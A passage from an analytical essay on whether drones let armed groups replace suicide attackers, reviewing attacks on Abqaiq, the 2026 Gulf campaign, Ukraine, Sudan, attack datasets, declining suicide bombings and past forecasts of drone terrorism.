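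The harm also spreads beyond the site. A town that loses its electricity may lose its water supply and mobile phone service too, even if the pumps and phone masts are undamaged.

Defence usually costs more than attack. An interceptor missile can cost several million dollars, and a defender needs interceptors wherever an attacker might strike. Equipment for stopping small drones is much cheaper, but each system covers only a small area and someone has to watch it constantly (Paterson and Khalil, 2026, *The ungoverned sky*). Governments therefore have to choose which sites to protect, and are unlikely to choose a rural substation.

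Premise 5 is easy to believe for such places. In 2022 gunmen attacked two substations in North Carolina and, according to Stein, cut power to roughly 45,000 customers for several days, without needing drones or anyone willing to die.

### Why the damage may not last

Owners can often work around damage. A grid operator can send electricity along another line, and an oil company can sell from its stocks while engineers replace the broken parts. Insurgents in Iraq repeatedly blew up pipelines in the years after the 2003 invasion. Repair crews often fixed them quickly, and any one explosion caused little loss, but the Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote in 2006 that the attacks had helped to keep Iraq's oil exports from recovering.

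If each successful attack stops output for ten days of repairs, one a year removes less than 3 percent of annual output, while one every twenty days removes half. The Iraqi insurgents who attacked pipelines could return because they expected to survive. An organisation that lost a volunteer in each attack could not have continued at that rate for long. Drones make repeated attacks easier at guarded sites too, which is probably their most important effect on infrastructure, but only for a group that can keep obtaining and launching them without being caught.

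Small outages also bring an attacker little publicity. There may be no deaths, and customers may blame a storm or an old cable. Choussat made a similar point about water treatment plants. Oil is an exception because traders react to threats as well as damage. A failed attack on the Saudi plant at Abqaiq in 2006 raised the oil price by $2 a barrel, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Saudi Arabian Oil Facilities* (2006).

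### Abqaiq in 2006 and 2019

Abqaiq, in eastern Saudi Arabia, is the world's largest oil processing plant. It prepares crude oil for shipping and can handle about seven million barrels a day. Attackers have struck it in a suicide attack by car and in a drone attack, which allows an unusual comparison of the two methods at the same site.

On 24 February 2006, al-Qaeda members drove cars full of explosives at the plant. Guards opened fire and the cars blew up, killing at least two attackers. Two guards also died. The attackers did not get past the outermost of three fences, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006), although the Washington Institute cites unofficial reports that they got further. The Saudi oil minister, quoted by Watkins (2006), said the attack caused a minor fire and no change in production.

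Abqaiq was well guarded. The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, employed what the Washington Institute called effectively a private army. The authorities had reportedly also planned for an attack from the air, in which a suicide attacker would crash a hijacked aircraft into the plant.

On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil facility and Khurais oilfield. Saudi output fell from 9.8 million barrels a day to 4.1 million, with 4.5 million of the loss from Abqaiq and 1.2 million from Khurais, according to Julian Lee's *Saudi oilfield attack recovery* (2019). The loss was about 5 percent of world supply. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose roughly 14 percent on the next trading day. By 27 September it was only $1.58 a barrel above its price before the attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*.

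Aramco restored total output to 10 million barrels a day in ten days (McQue, 2020), but it did not expect to regain its full capacity of 12 million until the end of November (Fortune, 2019). In the meantime it sold oil from storage and exported about a million barrels a day that its own refineries would otherwise have used. Aramco said it missed no shipments to foreign customers, though an analyst told McQue that it had postponed some. Julian Lee thought at the time that official figures suggesting the industry was almost back to normal might be too simple.

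McQue also quotes Bob McNally, a former White House energy adviser, who credited the quick recovery partly to spare capacity at the plant and partly to the attackers' poor aim. Another analyst in the same article worried about the attack's precision. Both may be right, since weapons can reach the correct plant from hundreds of miles away and still do less damage than they could have.

Nobody has established who launched the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities. The Houthis claimed responsibility. The United States, Saudi Arabia and European powers blamed Iran, according to Nichols's *UN investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (2020), and Iran denied it. The UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020) concluded that the Houthis were unlikely to be responsible because the weapons could not have flown that far from Houthi territory.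 It did not blame anyone else, as The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* notes.

This dispute could hardly have arisen in 2006, because the attackers died at the plant and the Saudi authorities found two of them on an existing wanted list. Drones leave wreckage but no attacker's body, so a state can use them and deny responsibility.

The comparison supports one part of the argument, since fences and guards that stopped a suicide attack did not stop weapons from the air. It does not support the idea that a lack of willing people protected oil plants, because al-Qaeda found men prepared to die at Abqaiq, and they were stopped at the fence.

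Comparing the 2006 and 2019 attacks does not isolate the effect of drones, because almost everything else differed too. The 2006 attackers were a small group with a few cars, while those in 2019 had long-range drones and missiles, and probably a government behind them. A drone might have got over the fence in 2006, but the cheap commercial models such a cell could buy carry only a few pounds, far less than a car, so it might have caused little more than the minor fire the minister described. It is also unknown how much of the 2019 damage came from drones and how much from missiles.

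### A third attack on Abqaiq

Drones hit Abqaiq again on 27 July 2026, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Houthis claimed to have struck the facilities that feed Saudi Arabia's Red Sea export route. Riyadh said the drones had come from Iraq and blamed Iran-backed militias, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yemen says drones hit Saudi crude lines to Yanbu, Riyadh blames Iraq* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Strike Took Saudi Refinery Offline Through Mid-August* (2026) cites reports that Houthis may have launched some of the drones from Iraq alongside those militias.

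| | February 2006 | September 2019 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Al-Qaeda | Disputed; Houthis claimed it, others blamed Iran | Disputed; Houthis claimed it, Riyadh blamed militias in Iraq |
| Weapons | Cars driven by suicide attackers | Drones and missiles | Drones |
| Output lost at Abqaiq | None | 4.5 million barrels a day | Not published |
| Recovery | None needed | National output in ten days, full capacity expected after about eleven weeks | Unreported in October |
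| Oil price | Up $2 a barrel | Up roughly 14 percent in one trading day | Down over the week |

Satellite images showed burn marks at the plant in 2026, but Aramco had not commented on its condition by October, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Abqaiq oil processing facility* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries on energy, listed the attack among the causes of a fall in Saudi output in August. Attacks on export routes and tankers also contributed, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of the damage at Abqaiq.

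The oil price is a rough sign of how much attention each attack got. By July 2026, traders had already seen five months of attacks on Gulf energy, and another one frightened them less than the 2019 attack had. Attackers who depend on shock may find that repeated attacks have less effect.

### The Gulf campaign of 2026

The war produced the largest set of attacks on oil and gas facilities so far. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, reported in *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) that Iran and allied groups in Iraq carried out at least 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in six Gulf states between 28 February and 30 July. Of these attacks, 48 percent were on energy facilities, including power and desalination plants, and 27 percent were on airports and ports. The count also includes attacks on high-rise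 and government buildings. Over 70 percent of the attacks did damage. The data do not separate drone attacks from missile attacks.

Defenders intercepted 18 of the 27 attacks in Saudi Arabia but only 5 of the 43 in Kuwait. ACLED adds that interceptors were running low and that American forces reportedly let some weapons pass if they did not threaten American troops. Many of the places hit were refineries, ports and international airports, which have guards and fences but had little protection from the air, and in some countries hardly any once interceptor stocks ran down.

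Iran appears to have used strikes on infrastructure to put pressure on governments and to have stopped when it expected to gain more by talking. ACLED counted 150 attacks in the first forty days, four during the ceasefire and negotiations that lasted until mid-June, and 18 in the following six weeks. Cheap weapons and exposed sites alone don't explain these changes, since Iran still had drones during the ceasefire and the refineries were still exposed. Iran also stopped hitting infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates after that country became more conciliatory, while attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain continued.

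Even in open war, fewer than a fifth of Iran's attacks on land in these countries were on non-military infrastructure. The rest were on military targets or on targets that ACLED does not specify.

### How quickly the Gulf recovered

By mid-April, the war had damaged about 50 energy facilities in the Gulf, at least eight of them severely, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Gulf Energy Disruption and the Fragility of Global Markets*. Refineries had lost about 2.4 million barrels a day of capacity. *Gulf war leaves $58 billion repair bill and a global equipment crunch*, by the consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that repairs to energy-linked infrastructure could cost $34 billion to $58 billion. Up to $19 billion of that is for Iran, which the United States and Israel were bombing, so the total is not a measure of drone damage.

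Saudi Arabia recovered fastest. On 8 April attacks reduced the flow through its East-West pipeline, which carries oil to the Red Sea, bypassing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. By 12 April the energy ministry reported that the pipeline was back at full capacity, about seven million barrels a day. Attack drones hit the pipeline, Aramco's biggest, again in September and burnt down a pumping station. Scores of bulldozers were working on a new pipeline the next day and pumping resumed within days, according to Gulf Times' *How Aramco learned to keep pumping oil under fire* (2026). But the flow had not fully recovered by 6 October, when the pipeline was carrying about 5.8 million barrels a day.

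Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, told Reuters that the company had learned from the 2019 attack. It formed rapid-response teams, stockpiled parts and now uses its own drones to inspect damage during an incident. He said that Aramco responds more than six times faster than the industry average. Nasser has customers to reassure, but the pipeline repairs support his general claim. By prompting these changes, the 2019 attack made later attacks on Aramco less effective.

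Qatar fared much worse. Attacks on 19 March destroyed two of the 14 production lines at Ras Laffan, where Qatar liquefies natural gas for export by ship, along with a plant that makes liquid fuels from gas. The two lines made up about 17 percent of capacity, and initial estimates were that repairs would take three to five years. On 5 December the energy minister said that the fuel plant should restart within weeks and the lines by mid-2029, more than three years after the attacks, according to *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026).

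According to Rystad, some sites with limited damage and contractors already present reopened within weeks, while companies that have to rebuild complex equipment must wait for manufacturers and engineers who are already busy elsewhere. Spending more does not shorten the wait much. A single attack can therefore do lasting harm if it destroys something that takes years to make. In Qatar, causing such harm took an attack by a state at war.

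### Fear of sailing stopped more oil than fire did

Damage to plants caused the smaller part of the Gulf's losses. In April about 12 million barrels a day of crude oil and fuel could not reach the market, mainly because shipping through Hormuz had almost stopped, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. That was five times the refining capacity that the attacks had disabled. Qatar lost 17 percent of its liquefied gas capacity, but its exports from April to September were almost 90 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Ras Laffan LNG* (2026).

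Drones played a part in this, because Iran and its allies also used them to attack ships. But a blockade works by making crews and shipowners unwilling to sail, so a few successful attacks can keep hundreds of other ships in port. A fire at one refinery does not shut down others in the same way.

Saudi oil output also fell and then partly recovered. It was over 10 million barrels a day before the war, 6.24 million in August (the lowest since 1990), and about 8 million in September. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the August low to attacks that had restricted the kingdom's export routes.

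World supply then recovered faster than the repairs did. Tankers crossed Hormuz with their tracking signals off to avoid attack. By October the OPEC+ group of oil producers, which includes Russia and the Gulf states, was pumping 97 percent of its February volume, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). World supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October but was still 2.9 million below its level a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

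This resilience was expensive. IEA members agreed in March to release a record 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, and refilling the world's depleted inventories could take three years of extra production, according to S&P Global. Brent still cost about $96 a barrel in mid-November. Supply could catch up with demand partly because high prices had cut consumption.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022, using missiles and one-way attack drones. In June 2024 President Zelensky said that Russia had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak consumption. Ukraine repaired what it could, imported electricity from the European Union and rationed power through scheduled blackouts.

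In January 2026, a Russian attack left nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating, about half of the city's total, according to its mayor. A few days later, Zelensky declared an emergency in the energy sector. By then, more than three years of attacks had caused great hardship without forcing Ukraine to give in. The damage had continued despite extensive repairs, because Russia could attack a power station again after engineers had fixed it.

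Ukraine has similarly damaged Russia's oil refineries, mostly with drones. Stein reports that in August 2026 Ukrainian drones hit four oil facilities in three days, forcing one refinery to shut, and reached a petrochemical complex roughly 800 miles away. In April 2026 Russia's exports of refined products such as diesel fell by 340,000 barrels a day to the lowest level in the IEA's records, according to S&P Global. Its crude oil exports rose by 250,000 barrels a day that month, partly because damaged refineries could not process the crude.

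Russia recovered some of the lost income by selling the oil unrefined. This only partly offset the damage from the strikes, because crude usually sells for less than diesel and Russian drivers cannot use it as fuel.

People choose the targets of these long-range drones before launch, so the campaigns show what cheap, repeated, pre-programmed strikes can do, but not what full autonomy would add.

### Sudan

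The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023, are closer to the kind of attacker the argument concerns, because they are not a government, though they hold a great deal of territory. In May 2025 drones attacked Port Sudan, then the army's seat of government, for several days, setting fuel depots on fire and cutting the city's electricity. The army blamed the RSF. Sudan's government accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny.

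In the same month, drone strikes on power stations around Khartoum cut off electricity to the capital's water treatment plants. A cholera outbreak there then grew rapidly, and aid workers linked it to the loss of clean water. Stein also describes strikes on power stations and refineries in Sudan and Libya as devastating.

Sudan had no stores of spare parts like Aramco's, and engineers had to work in the middle of a civil war. The physical damage was far smaller than in the Gulf, but people could not switch to another source of clean water as buyers could with oil. Damage to infrastructure may therefore hurt people most in poor countries at war, but most writing about drones and infrastructure concerns rich countries.

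### What a small cell would lack

States or forces that hold territory carried out all of these campaigns. Russia, Ukraine and Iran make drones in large numbers. The Houthis, who account for a large share of the recorded drone attacks by non-state armed groups, have received their drones from Iran or built them with Iranian help. All four can launch from ground that the victim's police do not control, so they can strike again after a repair.

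A cell in a country at peace probably gets one attempt before the police start looking for it. At most, it might cut power to tens of thousands of people for a few days, as the North Carolina attack did. That would achieve little for a group trying to cripple an economy, but it could satisfy a lone actor who wants to cause alarm, such as the man the FBI stopped in 2024 from flying a drone with explosives into a Tennessee substation.

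## What non-state armed groups have attacked with drones

The Houthis and the RSF attacked oil plants and power stations with drones, but the best records suggest that most armed groups used their drones against soldiers. If a lack of people to send had kept those groups from attacking infrastructure, they should have started once they had drones.

### Two counts of drone attacks

Hezbollah launched three armed drones at Israel in 2006, and Israeli jets shot down all three. The next recorded drone attack by a non-state armed group came eight years later. In *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?*, Haugstvedt and Jacobsen (2020) listed 440 attacks, nearly all between August 2016 and March 2020. Almost half came from an investigator's collection of Islamic State attacks. They found the others in the Global Terrorism Database, news reports and an online map of conflicts. Haugstvedt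 later extended the record to 1,122 attacks from 2006 to 2023.

| | 440 attacks, to March 2020 | 1,122 attacks, 2006 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military target | 57.0% | 50.5% |
| Unknown target | 16.8% | 24.6% |
| Hard target | 71.4% | 57.8% |
| Attacker used a single drone | 84.1% | 79.0% |
| Drone reached its target | 72.5% | 50.8% |
| Defenders reportedly stopped it | 21.8% | 37.3% |
| Average deaths, where known | 1.67 | 0.79 |

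The typical attack in the larger dataset is one drone flown at a military target, with about an even chance of reaching it. The average of 0.79 deaths per attack is too high for drones alone, because it includes two attacks in which the attackers also used missiles, on a military compound in Yemen in 2020 and a military college in Syria in 2023. Those two attacks killed at least 200 of the 494 people on record, and without them the average is about 0.5.

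Haugstvedt concludes that armed groups do not generally use drones to seek mass casualties. The low death toll alone doesn't prove this, because a group may try to kill many people and fail. The choice of targets is better evidence, since a group that wanted as many deaths as possible would probably not send half its drones against soldiers.

Haugstvedt and Jacobsen also found a strong statistical link between the attacking group and the kind of target it hit. They take this as a sign that groups pick targets deliberately, as the organisers of suicide attacks did.

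Another of their tests is less useful. Of the 406 attacks they could classify, 77 percent were on hard targets, far above the 50 percent they would expect if groups had no preference. But there is no reason to think that half of the available targets are hard. It would be better to compare these attacks with the same groups' attacks before they had drones, but neither dataset covers other kinds of attack. The data therefore show what groups attacked with drones, but not whether having drones changed their choice of targets.

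### The missing quarter

Armed groups probably did not start moving towards civilian targets, although the share of attacks on military targets fell from 57 to 50.5 percent. Haugstvedt could not identify the target in about a quarter of the larger dataset, mainly because defenders had stopped the drone on its way. Without the unknown targets, the military share was 68.5 percent in the first dataset and 67 percent in the second.

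Something similar may explain the drop in hard targets, which Haugstvedt attributes partly to attacks with unknown targets and partly to a stricter review of each case. If none of the attacks with unknown targets was labeled hard or soft, hard targets make up about 77 percent of the rest, the same share as in 2020.

Some of the attacks with unknown targets may still have been aimed at infrastructure. Defenders are most likely to stop drones that fly a long way over defended territory, as many of those aimed at Saudi Arabia did, and some of those were probably heading for airports or oil plants. However, news coverage inflates infrastructure's share of recorded attacks, because a burning refinery makes headlines around the world while a grenade dropped on a remote outpost may go unreported. Mexican officials, for example, report far more drone attacks by drug cartels than the 22 in Haugstvedt's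 data, but without the details needed to verify them.

The hard and soft labels are a poor measure of attacks on infrastructure. Haugstvedt counts most refineries as hard targets, so a group could switch from attacking barracks to attacking refineries without changing its share of hard targets. The categories of target are more informative. About 25 percent of the attacks remain after excluding military and unknown targets, and these include attacks on homes, government buildings and all other targets, as well as infrastructure.

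Even the categories can be hard to apply. In January 2026, Islamic State's branch in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, attacked a site in Niamey, Niger's capital, shared by the international airport and a military airbase. Anyone recording the attack has to decide whether the target was civilian or military. Reports also differed on whether the attackers had used drones or only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, according to *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack* (Serwat, 2026).

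### Why the Houthis are the exception

The Houthis carried out 431 of the 1,122 attacks, and Islamic State carried out 257. The Houthis carried out every recorded drone attack on commercial shipping, 88 percent of those on civilian airports and most of those on energy sites. Haugstvedt thinks they use drones to pressure other governments, as a state might use an air force.

The Houthis held territory, had long-range Iranian drones, and were fighting Saudi Arabia, whose government depends on oil revenue. With drones, they could strike many oil sites that a raiding party could have reached only by crossing a defended border and hundreds of miles of desert.

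But there is little sign that a shortage of suicide attackers had been holding these groups back. The terrorism researcher Mahmut Cengiz writes in his HSToday column *The Global Trajectory of Suicide Terrorism* that Iran-backed groups generally avoid suicide bombers and prefer mortars, rockets, missiles and drones. Groups with ties to Iran account for 53.9 percent of the drone attacks in Haugstvedt's data. Some of them once used suicide attackers, but Hezbollah's main suicide campaign ended in 1985, two decades before it launched its first armed drones.

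The Houthis, who best fit the prediction about infrastructure, therefore do not fit the premise about volunteers well. Their closest parallel is the RSF, which also holds territory and fights a government that depends on the sites it attacks.

### The record since 2023

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. By mid-2005, 32 groups had used suicide attacks, though the comparison is rough because ACLED includes gangs and small militias. Still, drones are clearly available to many organisations that never sent anyone on a suicide attack.

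Colombia shows how quickly drone attacks can increase. ACLED recorded one there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which covers only attacks that its database classes as terrorism, reports 77 for 2024 and 2025 combined, compared with ACLED's 187 and the ministry's 394. Comparisons between countries or years should therefore use a single source.

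Most of the drone attacks in Colombia hit police, army patrols and rival armed groups, though attacks affecting civilians also rose sharply. The main users include the ELN, a guerrilla army, and factions of the FARC that rejected its peace deal. The original FARC was among the world's most active attackers of infrastructure before it had drones. Its successors may still attack pipelines in other ways, but they have mostly used drones against armed opponents.

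ACLED's count of drone strikes probably misses many attacks on soldiers. According to *The war from the sky* (2025), ACLED's study of Myanmar, it records drone strikes during active fighting as battles.

In West Africa, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, recorded 245 drone incidents by armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. Of these, 69 percent struck fixed sites. The sites they list are army bases, outposts, militia camps and police posts, not mines or fuel depots. In the largest single attack, in March 2026, the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group, used about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes warn that the same groups could in future attack gold mines, pipelines and ports within their reach.

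JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, carries out more of these drone attacks than any other group in the region. ASIS International's *Terrorism Dropped in 2025* quotes the Global Terrorism Index as finding that JNIM now targets supply chains to weaken governments. Yet the recorded drone attacks have mainly hit armed men. One likely reason is that fighters can stop a lorry on an unguarded road without a drone, just as insurgents in Iraq could blow up pipelines without suicide attackers.

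The pattern in Haugstvedt's data therefore holds in Colombia and the Sahel. Most groups use drones mainly against armed enemies. Sustained attacks on infrastructure come from groups that fight much as states do, including the Iraqi militias that took part in Iran's campaign in the Gulf.

The Global Terrorism Index recorded 2,944 attacks in 2025, nearly 22 percent fewer than the year before, even as drones spread. Deaths fell by 28 percent to 5,582. If the strong version of the argument were right, attacks should have multiplied. But the index leaves out much of the fighting in which armed groups use drones, and many things besides drones affect the total.

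### Suicide attacks fell before drones spread

Suicide attacks have declined steeply over the same decade, but that alone doesn't show that drones replaced suicide attackers. The longest series of counts comes from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research centre at Tel Aviv University. INSS requires at least two independent sources for each attack and counts coordinated bombings as one attack, according to its *Suicide Attacks in 2015*. The second series in the table comes from the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center (GTTAC), which Cengiz helps to run.

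| Year | INSS | GTTAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 592 | |
| 2015 | 452 | |
| 2016 | 469 | |
| 2017 | 348 | |
| 2018 | 293 | 306 |
| 2019 | 149 | 245 |
| 2020 | 127 | 121 |
| 2021 | 74 | 104 |
| 2022 | 31 | 98 |
| 2023 | | 100 |
| 2024 | | 55 |

The two series differ widely in some years, and by 2022 GTTAC's figure was three times INSS's. Attacks are hard to count during wars. According to INSS's *Suicide Attacks in 2018*, Islamic State used suicide bombers as an ordinary part of its battles in Iraq and Syria and published figures that nobody could confirm. The group claimed 771 suicide attacks for 2017, while INSS attributed 220 to it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Think tank*. Both series still show a very large fall.

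Cengiz argues that suicide attacks have declined mainly because groups have switched to mortars, rockets, missiles and drones, which put fewer of their members at risk. He cites a rise in the share of terrorist attacks involving explosives, from 17 percent in 2022 to 31 percent in 2024, but that category covers far more than drones. He also cites the 2,026 attacks that Iran-backed groups carried out with such weapons in 2024, but those groups generally avoided suicide bombers, so they can't account for much of the decline.

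The timing also counts against the idea that drones replaced suicide attacks. Nearly three-quarters of the fall in GTTAC's suicide-attack figures between 2018 and 2024 had happened by 2020. The first recorded drone attack by an armed group in the Sahel was in September 2023, and the surge in drone attacks in Colombia came later still. In Haugstvedt's data, every year from 2018 to 2022 had fewer drone attacks than 2017. INSS's count of suicide attacks fell by 91 percent, from 348 in 2017 (Mendelboim and Schweitzer 2018, *Report on Suicide Attacks in 2017*) to 31 in 2022.

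### Group by group

If drones had replaced suicide attackers, organisations should have given up suicide attacks as they took up drones. The suicide attack figures in this table are from GTTAC, except Islamic State's, which are from INSS.

| Group or country | Suicide attacks | Drone attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State and its partners | About 330 in 2016, about 20 in 2021 | 257 by Islamic State up to 2023, few of them after early 2020 |
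| Somalia, mostly al-Shabaab | 33 in 2018, 11 in 2024 | Al-Shabaab is still developing its drones |
| Pakistan, several groups | 7 in 2021, 31 in 2023 | At least 405 in 2025 |
| Nigeria, mostly Boko Haram and Islamic State's West African branch | 1 in 2022, 12 in 2024 | The West African branch's first came in December 2024 |
| JNIM | 14 from 2018 to 2024 | More than 100 in three years |

Islamic State is the most important case because it carried out so many drone attacks and suicide attacks. Its use of drones peaked in 2017, when it was defending Mosul and Raqqa and still sending large numbers of suicide bombers. Its use of both then declined. INSS's *Suicide Bombings Worldwide in 2019* attributes much of that year's drop in suicide attacks to the group's military defeat, which deprived it of territory, income and new recruits. Foreign recruits had carried out most of its suicide bombings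 in Iraq and Syria, and new ones stopped arriving.

Islamic State's experience as its volunteers ran out is some of the best evidence that the supply of willing people can limit suicide attacks. But the group did not fly more drones to replace them, which suggests that drones were not an easy substitute. This was probably because, when it lost its cities, it also lost its workshops, its money and safe places to launch from.

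The Afghan Taliban, by contrast, stopped because they took over the country in August 2021 and no longer had a government to overthrow. They carried out about 38 suicide attacks in 2020 and about 15 in 2021, the last in early August, according to INSS's *Suicide Attacks Worldwide in 2021*. That drop accounts for a large part of the worldwide fall between those two years.

In Somalia, suicide attacks fell while al-Shabaab was still working with the Houthis to develop its own drones, according to ADF Magazine, which is published by US Africa Command. JNIM comes closest to using drones instead of suicide attackers. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence involving the group in three years. But JNIM had carried out only about two suicide attacks a year, so its drones can't have replaced many.

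To explain the decline in suicide attacks, INSS's *Suicide Attacks Worldwide in 2022* points to armed groups' loss of territory and leaders, better security forces and the withdrawal from Muslim countries of foreign troops, whose presence had drawn volunteers. It infers that organisations decided to protect their remaining members and concentrate on other methods. Drones may be one of those methods, though INSS has not listed them among the causes. They came too late to have caused most of the decline, but they may help to keep suicide attacks rare now that armed groups can buy them easily.

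### Groups that use both

Drone attacks and suicide attacks have both become common in Pakistan. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that Pakistani security forces faced at least 405 attacks with quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, in 2025. The attackers included the Pakistani Taliban, which is separate from the Afghan Taliban. In March, the group claimed two coordinated suicide attacks on a military base that killed 12 people. In June, it rammed a vehicle full of explosives into an army convoy, killing 13 soldiers.

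The size of Pakistan's increase in suicide attacks is uncertain. An institute in Islamabad counted 15 in 2022, according to The Media Line (2023), while INSS counted five. The institute counted 29 in 2023, and Dawn's *Pakistan witnessed highest number of suicide attacks since 2014* (2023) reports that nearly half targeted security forces. So Pakistani militants were using both drones and suicide attackers against security forces.

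In April 2026, JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front seized parts of the northern Malian city of Kidal in an assault that included drone strikes on army positions. In the same offensive, a suicide car bomb killed Mali's defence minister, according to the trade site Counter-IED Report.

The strong version of the argument has an exception for groups that value the sacrifice itself, as jihadist groups do. In *Suicide Bombings Worldwide in 2020*, Schweitzer, Mendelboim and Hendler-Bloom (2021) expected these groups to keep using suicide attacks for their religious meaning, even apart from their practical advantages.

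Practical reasons may be enough to explain why suicide attacks have lasted. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Human Bomb* argues that no guided weapon can match a person who walks to the target and already knows the mission. A car bomb is also much larger than anything a quadcopter can carry. Between 2019 and 2022, the average suicide attack in INSS's data killed between 6 and 12 people, compared with fewer than one for the average drone attack in Haugstvedt's data.

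## Predictions of drone terrorism in countries at peace

Most drone attacks by armed groups have taken place in wars, but many warnings about drones concerned countries at peace. Romaniuk and Burgers considered the threat to civilians more troubling than the threat to American soldiers abroad, because civilians would be harder to defend. Attackers in peaceful countries rarely control territory, so they have to prepare in secret. Still, if drones remove the main obstacle to attacks, some should have happened there by now.

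### Four forecasts

In January 2017, Romaniuk and Burgers predicted that militant groups would probably use drones in more attacks "over the next decade". They were right, as the figures from Colombia, the Sahel and Pakistan show, but their prediction covered the whole world and the increase came mostly in countries with armed conflicts. Rogers also made a good prediction in September 2012, that armed groups would have armed drones within a few years. The next recorded drone attack by such a group came about two years later.

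Romaniuk and Burgers also cited other analysts' prediction that within a decade drones as small as a fly would be able to kill a person. None of the attacks or plots below involved a drone like that.

On 4 August 2018, attackers flew two explosive-laden drones at Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro during a public event in Caracas. He survived. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Approaching a "New Normal"*, published that month, called terrorist attacks with armed drones "a near fait accompli in the not-so-distant future". The World Economic Forum's *Drone terrorism is now a reality* is the same article under another title, so the two count as one forecast.

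This forecast has no deadline, so it would be very hard to prove wrong. According to the same article, Islamic State was already using armed drones in Syria, so the forecast was already true of war zones when it appeared. The article also warned that the next assassination attempt could well succeed. In 2021 attackers sent drones with explosives to the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, and that attempt failed too.

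International Policy Digest's *Terrorists and the Weaponization of Drones*, written days after the attack on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, said it was "probably only a matter of time" before an Islamic State supporter attempted a drone attack in the West. Unlike most such warnings, it added that an attack by a supporter without the group's resources would probably kill far fewer people than a mass shooting or a vehicle attack. Nobody can test this until such an attack happens, but it fits Haugstvedt's data, in which the average drone attack killed fewer than one person.

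The latest forecast comes from Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank on policing. In the forum's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), he wrote in May that a drone attack in the United States was "only a matter of time" and named that summer's football World Cup as a possible target. No drone attack took place at the tournament.

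| Forecast | What it predicted | Deadline | Result by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romaniuk and Burgers, January 2017 | More drone attacks by militant groups, anywhere | January 2027 | Correct, mostly because of wars |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute and World Economic Forum, August 2018 | Terrorist attacks with armed drones | None | Already true of war zones when published |
| International Policy Digest, September 2019 | An attempted attack in the West by an Islamic State supporter | None | Correct only if a plot that police stopped counts as an attempt |
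| Police Executive Research Forum, May 2026 | An attack in the United States | None | Has not happened |

A forecast of drone attacks needs a deadline or a rate to be useful. Saying that an attack is "only a matter of time" commits the forecaster to very little, because it would be true even if a country had only one attack per century on average.

### Plots and attacks since 2017

For scoring these forecasts, an attack means launching an armed drone at a target, whether or not it hits, and a plot means planning to do so. The table lists the main cases in countries without fighting on the ground. Most come from Paterson and Khalil and from Dass's *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (2026).

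| Date | Place | Reported target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Caracas, Venezuela | President Maduro | The attack failed |
| 2020 | Pennsylvania, United States | A power station | No reported success |
| 2024 | Arizona, United States | The Phoenix Pride parade | Police arrested a teenager |
| 2024 | Tennessee, United States | A power station in Nashville | Skyler Philippi pleaded guilty in September 2025 |
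| October 2025 | Belgium | The prime minister, Bart De Wever, and other politicians | Police arrested the suspects |
| November 2025 | Queensland, Australia | Not stated | Police arrested seven people |
| March 2026 | Kuwait | Vital infrastructure | The authorities arrested an alleged Hezbollah cell |
| June 2026 | Washington, United States | A cage-fighting show at the White House | Prosecutors charged eight men |

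Two of these cases are hard to classify. Paterson and Khalil attribute the Pennsylvania incident to far-right accelerationists, people who want to hasten the collapse of society, but they do not describe what happened at the site. According to Dass, the Kuwaiti cell had at least six small drones, though it may have wanted them for scouting. Kuwait was also hardly at peace, since Iran was bombarding it that month.

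In the White House case, the most recent, the plotters allegedly planned to use drones and guns against a show held for the nation's 250th anniversary. Law enforcement learned of the threat four days beforehand. Smyth (2026), in *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot*, reports that two of the eight pleaded not guilty in July and that a judge set their trial for September. The group's grievances reportedly included government corruption and the amount of water that data centres use. If the charges are accurate, people who were angry about data centres planned to attack a crowd rather than infrastructure.

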